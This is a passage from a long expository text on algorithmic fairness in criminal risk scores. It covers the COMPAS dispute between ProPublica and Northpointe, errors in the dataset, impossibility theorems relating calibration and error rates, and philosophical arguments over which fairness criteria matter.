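Northpointe also complained that merging the medium and high bands had inflated the false positive rates. It had, but a gap remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, those of 8 or more, as a flag. The rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, and the ratio between them rose from about two to about three.

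### The criminologists' rejoinder

In September 2016 a journal of the federal probation system published a harsher attack, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS or for the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken accusation of bias would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment, because they thought scores based on data might be less biased than officials' judgment.

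Their test came from the standards for educational and psychological testing and, like Cleary's test of the SAT, compares people with equal scores. For 5,278 Black and white defendants, they reported these shares with a new arrest within two years:

| COMPAS rating | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All ratings | 39% | 52% |

The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, so the tool ranked people about equally well within each group. Adding race to a regression that already included age, sex and the COMPAS score made no significant difference to the prediction of a new arrest. Flores and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias.

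Flores and colleagues had a good case by Cleary's definition. Where the table shows different reoffending rates for the same rating, Black defendants reoffended slightly more than white defendants, so the ratings did not overstate their risk relative to white defendants. But Flores and colleagues also recalculated the error rates and reproduced ProPublica's gap. When medium and high ratings both counted as flagged, the false positive rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When only high ratings counted, they were 14 and 5 percent. The rejoinder describes this as a somewhat different pattern of results, but the figures do not clearly support that description.

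They also objected that ProPublica had tested the reoffending scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had built the scales for people on probation or parole. This is a good point, but it counts against Broward County at least as much as against ProPublica, because the county was giving these scores to judges at bail hearings.

### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica agreed that the flags were about equally reliable but stood by its findings. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's.

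ProPublica added a comparison between the share of defendants COMPAS had flagged and the share who had a new arrest. Among Black defendants, COMPAS had flagged 59 percent, and 51 percent had a new arrest. Among white defendants, it had flagged 35 percent, and 39 percent had a new arrest. It had therefore flagged too many Black defendants and too few white defendants. This is Thorndike's criterion from 1971, which ProPublica seems to have arrived at independently. It uses the ratio of people selected to people who have the outcome, which is 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants.

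Whether COMPAS flags too many people depends on the threshold, however. If only the high band counts as a flag, the figures of Flores and colleagues show 845 Black defendants flagged and 1,661 rearrested, compared with 223 white defendants flagged and 822 rearrested. COMPAS then flags too few people in both groups, so it no longer overestimates either one. The ratio of flagged to rearrested defendants is still higher for Black defendants (0.51) than for white defendants (0.27).

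In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but ProPublica overlooked that Black defendants had higher odds before scores were considered. Those odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.71, a 63 percent chance of a new arrest. For white defendants, the initial odds were 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, a 59 percent chance.

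By the end of 2016, four research teams had separately concluded that no tool could satisfy both sides while the groups' arrest rates differed, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

### Errors in the dataset

ProPublica put its data online, where hundreds of researchers could check or reuse it, but it took three years for anyone to point out a basic error. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the number of defendants by the date of their COMPAS score. A two-year follow-up that ended on April 1, 2016 should include nobody scored after April 1, 2014, but the file had 998 such people, all of whom had reoffended.

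The cause was a rule that kept anyone whom ProPublica had observed for two years or who had a new arrest within two years. For example, a defendant scored in October 2014, 18 months before the records ended, stayed in the file if they had a new arrest in 2015 but dropped out if they had no new arrest, because two years had not passed.

Removing the 998 people lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It affects the two sides of the dispute very differently:

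| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction removes only people with a new arrest, so the false positive rates do not change. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its error. The correction affects Northpointe's figures more, since about half of all flags are now wrong and the racial gap in their reliability grows from about 4 to about 6 percentage points. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the error when they reanalysed the data.

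### Age and the secret formula

ProPublica's second claim, that Black defendants got higher scores than similar white defendants, held up less well. Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They reasoned that a person with no record and no other risk factors should have the lowest raw score possible at that age, so the lowest scores at each age should show the effect of age alone. Northpointe's documents imply that this effect is a straight line, but the lowest scores formed a curve that falls steeply for young adults and flattens later. By this estimate, Borden, who was 18, would start about 1.1 raw points above Prater, who was 41, a gap roughly twice the typical error of the researchers' models.

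ProPublica's regression used three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. This put 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds in the same group, although COMPAS scores them quite differently. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so a regression with such broad age groups can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve, adding race to their most accurate model reduced its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

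They call this a hypothesis, and it has a major weakness because the data contain none of the answers about work, education or drug use, which make up 22 of the 26 items in the general score. Still, the 45 percent figure is not good evidence that COMPAS penalises race as such. The gap in error rates can arise without such a penalty, since a model that used only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

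Rudin and colleagues think that secrecy is a more pressing problem than either side's definition of fairness. They found people with long criminal records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but the lowest possible score for violence. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a clerk mistyped something or the formula gives such a record little weight. If the company had published the formula, defendants could have caught such mistakes, and ProPublica would not have had to guess how age affects the score. Publication would not have settled which total to divide the errors by when measuring fairness.

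### Could untrained people do as well?

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether COMPAS was worth having. They recruited 400 people online, showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The descriptions included facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. On average the participants were right 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. According to their paper's abstract, which the research blog beSpacific reprints, the participants' predictions were also about as fair as the tool's, and a simple formula with only two features did nearly as well as COMPAS. The two features were age and the number of previous convictions.

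The company objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not tested their own model on outside data. The first objection is correct but does little to defend COMPAS, because the extra items are still unnecessary if 26 items and two ages predict no better than two facts.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result: people were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They suspected that the set-up had raised people's accuracy, because participants saw only the most useful facts and learned after every guess whether it was right, while a judge reads a thick file and may never find out what happened. When the task was to predict a violent offence, which only 11 percent of defendants committed, people were right 83 percent of the time with feedback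 and 60 percent without it. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, the same as a rule that never flags anyone.

Comparing rankings is fairer. In a separate dataset scored with the LSI-R, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten more facts about each person and no feedback. The half of the group that participants ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of the people who returned to prison or jail, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The half that the LSI-R ranked as riskiest included 74 percent. So Dressel and Farid's result holds for COMPAS under the conditions they tested, but it is weak evidence that judges could predict equally well without a tool.

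### The data as a benchmark

Barenstein called ProPublica's file perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness. Researchers who invent a method for making predictions fairer often test it on the Broward defendants and report how far the racial gap shrinks. In 2021 Bao and colleagues advised against this because, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) recounts, they feared that results taken out of context would mislead the wider debate on criminal justice. Their concerns, listed in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), include unreliable records of race, racial bias in the other facts about each defendant, and the use of rearrest as a measure of reoffending. A method can therefore equalise every figure in the file without making the treatment of real defendants more equal.

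Researchers have struggled to follow the warning because they need to compare new methods with old ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts the concerns but still reports results on COMPAS, as a "technical comparison" with an earlier paper that used it.

### Men and women

The dispute was about race, but the same data show the reverse pattern for sex. Error rates for men and women are similar, so a test like ProPublica's shows little disparity. A test like Northpointe's does show one, because 47.5 percent of women with a high rating had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. A judge who treats a woman's score of 8 as equal to a man's overestimates her risk.

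Flores and colleagues' regression shows the same thing, although they discuss only race. At the same age, race and COMPAS score, a woman's odds of a new arrest were 0.61 times a man's. If COMPAS is not racially biased because equal scores mean equal risk across races, then by the same reasoning it is biased against women.

This is probably because women reoffend less often than men with similar records, and the score does not take sex into account. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it. Using it would treat men and women with identical answers differently, which would violate fairness through unawareness.

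### Where COMPAS is used

COMPAS remained in use after the dispute. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it as one of the most used risk assessment instruments in the United States, with versions for young offenders, for women and for people leaving prison after long sentences. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing in 2016 and, according to The Washington Post (2016), cited the dispute in its ruling. Later that year, Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

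## Which definitions conflict, and why?

COMPAS roughly passed Northpointe's test and clearly failed ProPublica's. A better tool might have narrowed the gap ProPublica found. But as long as the groups had different arrest rates, no tool could have passed both tests exactly unless it never flagged anyone wrongly. This follows from an equation that holds whatever the counts in the four cells.

### One equation for the four cells

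The equation applies to a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It relates the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), and its derivation takes three steps.

1. In this group *pN* people reoffend, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses. The number of true positives is therefore TP = (1 − FNR) × *pN*.
2. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, TP / (TP + FP). Solving for the false positives gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. If PPV is 60 percent, for example, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives.
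3. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people do not reoffend, so FPR = FP / ((1 − *p*)*N*).

Putting the first two results into the third cancels *N* and leaves

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. The identity follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any method of flagging people, including a judge's intuition. For group A in the running example, where half the people reoffend, it gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40 percent, as before.

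Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in group B reoffend, instead of the 200 assumed earlier. The tool flags 300 people, and 180 of them reoffend.

| Group B | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The tool looks even-handed on two of the three measures:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
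| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 300 / 500 = 60% | 180 / 300 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 300 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But the tool is more than twice as likely to flag a non-reoffender in group A as one in group B. The whole difference comes from the odds of reoffending, *p* / (1 − *p*), which are 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B.

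Equalising the false positive rates shifts the disparity to predictive value or the false negative rate. Suppose the authority lowers group A's false positive rate to 17 percent and still catches 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Only about 86 people are then wrongly flagged, and the positive predictive value rises to 300 / 386, or about 78 percent. A flag now means a 78 percent risk in group A and a 60 percent risk in group B. This option requires a more accurate tool, because raising the threshold would also lose some true positives. If the authority instead holds group A's predictive value at 60 percent, the identity implies a false negative rate of 74 percent, so the tool misses 371 reoffenders. The authority could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging more people in group B until the rate there reaches 40 percent. That takes 280 false positives, and only 39 percent of the flags in group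 B would then be right.

The identity allows an exception that summaries often omit. If PPV is 100 percent, the right-hand side is zero whatever the base rate. A tool that flagged 300 reoffenders in group A, 180 in group B and nobody else would have equal PPVs and equal error rates, although it missed 40 percent of reoffenders. Matsui Smola and Smola include this case in their version of the result. The tool would still violate sufficiency, because 29 percent of unflagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 15 percent in group B.

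The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from the base rates. On ProPublica's original figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors. Black defendants had higher odds of a new arrest (a factor of 1.63). COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested than of the white defendants who were (1.38). Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which lowered the ratio (0.85). A different threshold would change the last two factors but not the first.

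The harm from unequal false positive rates depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If flagged prisoners serve 24 extra months, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 9.6 extra months in group A and 4.1 in group B. Chouldechova proves that under such a policy the difference between the groups' averages always equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

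### Why better scores do not remove the conflict

Chouldechova's result concerns flags, so one might hope that the trouble lies in cutting a score at a threshold and that the scores themselves could be fair in every sense. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved otherwise. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
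- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two conditions on averages are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match. Even so, by the theorem, all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof uses school algebra, with scores written as fractions, so that 0.3 means a 30 percent risk. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them reoffend. The two numbers also match at every other score, so the scores of a whole group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, which is 500 in group A and 300 in group B.

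Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. By assumption, both are the same in the two groups. Adding up the scores in each group gives

Group A: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500

Group B: 700*x* + 300*y* = 300

The equation for group A gives *y* = 1 − *x*. Substituting this into the equation for group B leaves 400*x* = 0, so *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who does not reoffend must score exactly 0 and everyone who does must score exactly 1, which is perfect prediction.

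For any base rate, the equation is

(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

Each base rate gives a different straight line, and all the lines meet at the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1. If two groups have the same base rate, their lines coincide and both groups can share any point on the line. The three conditions are then compatible but not guaranteed, because a tool can still predict better for one group than for the other. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets the conditions in that case, but such a score doesn't help anyone make decisions.

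The proof holds however the scores were produced. It covers formulas that use race and formulas that omit it, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human decision-makers. Replacing a risk tool with a panel of experts who estimate percentages would not avoid the conflict, and cleaner data would avoid it only if the cleaning made the base rates equal.

The theorem also applies to scores that are ranks rather than percentages, such as those from COMPAS, if they satisfy sufficiency. Replacing each rank with the share of people at that rank who reoffend produces a calibrated score. Matsui Smola and Smola use this step to extend the theorem from calibration to sufficiency.

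### The three pairs

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues sets separation against sufficiency. Independence conflicts with each of them too. When base rates differ, the exceptions are few:

| Pair | What could satisfy both | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Only a perfect score | The lines for the two groups meet only at perfect prediction |
| Independence and separation | Only a useless score | Equal error rates produce unequal shares of flags unless the flags ignore the outcome |
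| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing | The same scores with the same meaning imply the same base rate |

Independence and sufficiency conflict most severely. Independence here requires that equal numbers of people in groups A and B have each score, and sufficiency requires that a given score goes with the same reoffending rate in both groups. If both held, equal numbers of people would reoffend in the two groups, but 500 reoffend in one and 300 in the other. Even a perfect score would violate independence, because it would flag those same 500 and 300 people.

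Independence and separation can hold together, but only at the price of a useless tool. Let TPR be the share of reoffenders the tool flags, which is 1 − FNR. If both groups have the same error rates, the tool flags these shares:

Group A: 0.5 × TPR + 0.5 × FPR

Group B: 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR

The shares flagged in the two groups differ by 0.2 × (TPR − FPR), so they match only if TPR equals FPR. The tool then flags people who reoffend and people who do not at the same rate, so it predicts reoffending no better than chance.

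Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. In their invented figures, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but only 200 of 2,000 young workers would. If the bank selects 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not in both groups, it satisfies independence and separation, but its selection does not distinguish between them. A better method that selects 70 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not in both groups still satisfies separation. It violates independence, however, because the bank selects 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young ones. If the bank restores independence by selecting 30 percent of each group, while still selecting 70 percent of those who would repay, it violates separation, because it selects 10 percent of the experienced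 workers who would not repay and 26 percent of the young workers who would not.

Bargh and colleagues therefore want institutions to examine base rates before they enforce independence. That is sensible, but an institution that chose independence because it lacks outcome records cannot examine them or measure how equal selection rates affect error rates.

### Calibration with one kind of error equalised

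An institution that requires calibrated scores can sometimes also equalise one kind of error across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is possible and what it requires. It uses average scores to define the false positive rate as *x*, the average score of people who do not reoffend, and the false negative rate as 1 − *y*, where *y* is the average score of people who do.

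Suppose the best calibrated scores available give *x* = 0.25 in group A and *x* = 0.20 in group B. The authority cannot improve group A's scores, so it can equalise *x* only by making group B's scores worse. The method of Pleiss and colleagues does this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in group B with the group's base rate, 0.30. The scores stay calibrated because 30 percent of a random selection from group B will reoffend. If the authority replaces the scores of half the group, *x* rises to 0.25, halfway between 0.20 and 0.30, and matches group A's.

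The random replacement also widens the gap in the other error rate, 1 − *y*, which is 0.25 in group A and rises from 0.47 to 0.58 in group B. A prisoner in group B with a spotless record might also have a score of 0.05 replaced by 0.30 at random. Pleiss and colleagues themselves point out that the method helps nobody in group A and treats people within group B arbitrarily. They also prove that, starting from the best available scores, no other calibrated method can equalise the chosen error with lower error rates.

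Sometimes even this is impossible. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in group B 0.30, so *x* in that group can never exceed 0.30. If the best score for group A has *x* = 0.40, no calibrated score for group B can match it. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to equalise false positive rates in the COMPAS data. In a dataset on income, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. They had more success with a dataset on heart disease, where they counted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm and equalised the weighted error rate between middle-aged and older adults. That rate was already nearly equal under the original scores, so only a small adjustment was needed.

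### How close is close enough?

All the results so far require exact equality, which hardly any auditor would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if their three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a bound that makes "nearly" clearer. For a calibrated score, the groups' average scores must differ in at least one outcome class by at least the gap between the base rates multiplied by the average distance between a person's score and the actual outcome. If the base rates are 20 points apart and scores miss the outcome by 40 points on average, the minimum difference is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 points. Some institutions might accept a difference of that size.

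Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners have taken the impossibility results too seriously. They asked how often the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value can all be close to equal across two groups. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations worked when the groups' base rates were up to 10 points apart, and some worked when the gap was 20. Working combinations were most common when both base rates were near 50 percent.

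No tool may be able to reach some combinations of rates that are arithmetically possible, so Bell and colleagues tested five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and US census data. For each task they used a solver to look for a list of people to flag, with 30 percent of the flags wrong, that kept all three measures close across groups. The solver found at least one such list in 29 of 32 cases. One of the three failures was a German examination, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban students. A census task about travel time had a slightly larger gap between racial groups, from 49 to 69 percent, but had solutions for lists covering 5 to 55 percent of the people.

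These results establish less than the paper's title suggests. The solver used everyone's actual outcome to select whom to flag, which is information a parole board does not have. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that suitable selections exist, not how to find them. They also found that approximate fairness is easier to achieve with short lists, which they attribute to the higher predictive value of the top scores. Part of the reason is simply that flagging few people limits how far the error rates can differ between groups. If a tool flags only 10 people in each of groups A and B, the false positive rates cannot exceed 2 percent and the false negative rates cannot fall below 96 percent. Both pairs of rates are then within 5 points of each other, no matter whom the tool flags.

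Suppose the running example allows positive predictive values of 62.5 percent in group A and 57.5 percent in group B, and error rates that differ by up to 5 points. The identity then implies that the tool can catch at most about 23 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 28 percent in group B, compared with 60 percent in both groups for the original tool. Approximate fairness is possible with these base rates, but at these predictive values the authority would have to miss roughly three quarters of the people it wants to identify. With a predictive value near 90 percent, the constraint almost disappears because there are so few false positives to divide between the groups.

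Bell and colleagues are probably right that several fairness definitions can be roughly satisfied at once in many uses where places are scarce and base rates differ modestly between groups, such as a tutoring programme for a small share of students. This is less likely in parole, where tools are often moderately accurate and flag a large share of prisoners. Dividing people by race and sex together also makes it harder to satisfy the definitions at once, because the largest gap between base rates can only stay the same or grow.

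### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

If a few fairness criteria conflict, an auditor might drop one and add others that are compatible. The theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola is about how much any such list of criteria can establish, and it applies even when base rates are equal and every criterion on the list holds exactly.

One can treat a fairness criterion as a comparison of averages. An auditor picks a quantity that depends on a person's file, averages it in each group and checks that the averages match. For independence, the quantity is 1 if the tool flags the person and 0 if it does not. For error rates, the auditor uses the same quantity but averages it only among people with the same outcome.

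The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds if the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the arrow still has some length because the groups differ. It is not at right angles to itself, so its own direction is an unlisted criterion that the groups fail. For example, if half of one group is aged 20 and half 60, while everyone in the other group is 40, the average ages match but the shares under 25 do not.

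Two groups can have the same error rate even when the errors fall on different kinds of people in each. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 percent of the people who would not reoffend in each group. In group A, all the wrong flags fall on people in prison for the first time, while in group B they are spread evenly. An auditor who compares only the overall rates will miss this difference, which many people would consider unfair.

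However, the theorem counts every remaining difference between the groups' data. Matsui Smola and Smola call the length of the arrow "residual unfairness", which assumes that any such difference is unfair. That assumption is too strong. A parole board that released everyone would treat both groups identically, but if the files recorded height and prisoners in one group were taller, the groups would still fail some criterion, even though height had no effect on any decision.

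One of the paper's own results shows the same difficulty. Two groups can have equal base rates, the same distribution of scores, the same error rates at every threshold and equally well calibrated scores, and still differ in their other data. By the theorem, there is then some criterion that they fail. According to an appendix, whether such a difference matters "depends on the application". The theorem therefore proves only that a finite checklist cannot certify that two groups have identical data. Whether a checklist can certify fairness depends on which differences are relevant, and no theorem about distributions can settle that.

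The result also assumes data that can take infinitely many values, but many tools in use have few possible values. The PSA's table for new arrests allows at most 288 combinations of answers, so 287 comparisons would establish that two groups have identical inputs. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so nine comparisons would establish independence, and nine in each outcome class would establish separation.

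Even for richer data, the remaining difference can be small. In tests on the COMPAS records, the two most informative criteria left about 10 percent of the squared difference between Black and white defendants' data. But those criteria were mathematical combinations of everything in the file, not quantities a court would recognise. For practical use, Matsui Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria to suit the setting. They suggest the priority may be equal error rates in criminal justice and selecting the same share of each group in hiring, but they do not argue for either choice.

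## Does fairness require any one of the criteria?

The theorems imply that when base rates differ, an institution has to violate some of the criteria. This is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires the criteria it violates. For example, if fairness requires calibration but not equal error rates, ProPublica's figures do not by themselves show that COMPAS is unfair. Philosophers have therefore asked, for each criterion, whether a fair tool must satisfy it and whether satisfying it is enough to make a tool fair. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, describes their findings as broadly negative, since few of the criteria may be necessary for fairness and none is sufficient. Calibration still has the strongest case for being necessary.

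### Coins in two rooms

One fair tool that violates a criterion is enough to prove that fairness does not require that criterion. Real tools are poor examples because people disagree about whether they are fair, so Hedden (2021) invents one in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person is randomly given a weighted coin and then randomly assigned to room A or B. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict better, and the predictions do not depend on the room.

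In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
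| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden tests, including independence, separation and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration, since 9 of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 get heads, 6 of the 10 with a score of 0.6, and so on. The violations occur because room A has mostly clear cases while room B has close calls. The theorems do not explain them, because the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. These include predictive parity, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, so the example does not support the company's argument either.

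Hedden gives the familiar argument for calibration that, without it, anyone using a score would have to interpret it differently for each group. The coin example adds little to this argument because no score occurs in both rooms, so there are no people with equal scores to compare across rooms.

The case against the other ten criteria is logically sound, but the rooms are very unlike races. Hedden acknowledges that a person's room does not influence the coin, whereas race influences both how people behave and what their files contain. A random draw would also split these 40 people this way only about once in 138 billion tries. Nobody suspects unfairness between the rooms because everyone knows people were assigned to them at random. If two racial groups differed this much, it would be reasonable to ask why. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, even if the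 violation is not unfair in itself.

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022), a published reply, starts from how we learn the chance of an outcome. Anyone can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a parole board cannot test a prisoner that way, so it relies on other people's records. A car insurer could base a driver's premium on that driver's own history or on the accidents of similar drivers. Viganò and colleagues hold that judging people by what others did fails to treat them as individuals, and is therefore wrong unless something outweighs it. Preventing serious harm might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from wrong predictions is proportionate across groups. Equal error rates might be what makes that harm proportionate, in which case they would be necessary for fair predictions about people, even though they are unnecessary for coins.

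This reply allows that fairness may require equal error rates but does not show that it does. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion would make the harm proportionate, and they acknowledge that some philosophers reject the duty to treat people as individuals. Their reply also does not seem to answer a second version of Hedden's example, in which an accurate tool predicts reoffending and the people it scored are then randomly assigned to two rooms. If judging people by others' records is wrong, it wrongs people in both rooms equally, so a difference in error rates between the rooms still does not look unfair.

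### What a score means

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups. In one of Hu's invented examples, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. The tool is calibrated by race and age, so among white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds with an 8, the outcome occurs for 80 percent of each group. But it occurs for 92.5 percent of men with an 8 and only 67.5 percent of women with an 8. Among 20-year-old white women with an 8, it occurs for 70 percent.

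Emily's risk could therefore be 80, 67.5 or 70 percent, depending on which group she is compared with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score of 8 only if race is the right way to group her. Hu finds that defenders of calibration assume this without arguing for it. Adding more groups cannot fully solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For any other tool, someone could define a group of the people it got wrong.

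Hu is right that calibration by race cannot determine what one person's score means, but it can still expose one kind of mistake. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for white defendants and a 60 percent risk for Black defendants. Judges who don't know this detain everyone with a score of 8 or more. A Black defendant with an 8 then has a 40 percent chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20 percent for a white defendant with the same score. The result is the same as if the judges had accurate scores and openly set a lower threshold for Black defendants, which is unfair whichever reference class is right for each defendant.

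But a calibrated tool can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show this with redlining. Suppose 300 of 1,000 loan applicants in a mostly Black neighbourhood would default, and the rate is the same for its Black and white residents. A bank that looks only at addresses gives all 1,000 a risk of 30 percent, which is calibrated for both races. If it lends only to people with a risk below 20 percent, it refuses everyone, including the 700 who would repay, although their incomes and credit histories could have identified many of them.

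It is also unclear whether fairness always requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen writes in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. An interviewer's rating of "strong candidate" probably predicts success better for some groups than for others, but few people would call the interviewer biased for that reason alone. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which a lack of calibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not, depending on how the scores affect the interests of the people in each group.

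Hellman (2020) goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that calibration is the wrong kind of criterion because it concerns what to believe, while fairness mostly concerns what to do. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrong criminal conviction is a much worse mistake. Equal scores therefore justify equal treatment only if errors are equally harmful. Long agrees that the harm from errors matters, and thinks it might justify different thresholds for Black and white defendants if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities.

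Still, beliefs and actions are hard to separate once an institution has fixed a threshold, because a misleading score then changes who goes to jail. Hellman allows that inaccuracy can be unfair, depending on its direction. If an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, it matters whether it gives men grades that are too low or too high. In Long's example the scores are too high for Black defendants, so Hellman's account can also count them as unfair.

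### The case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. His main example is a course in which every final paper deserves either an A or a B. The students are in two discussion sections, and in each section 80 percent of the Bs the grader gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
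| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 / 20 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as their counterparts in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the grader would have read his paper the same way there. Long argues that if a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that the rate is unfair to their group.

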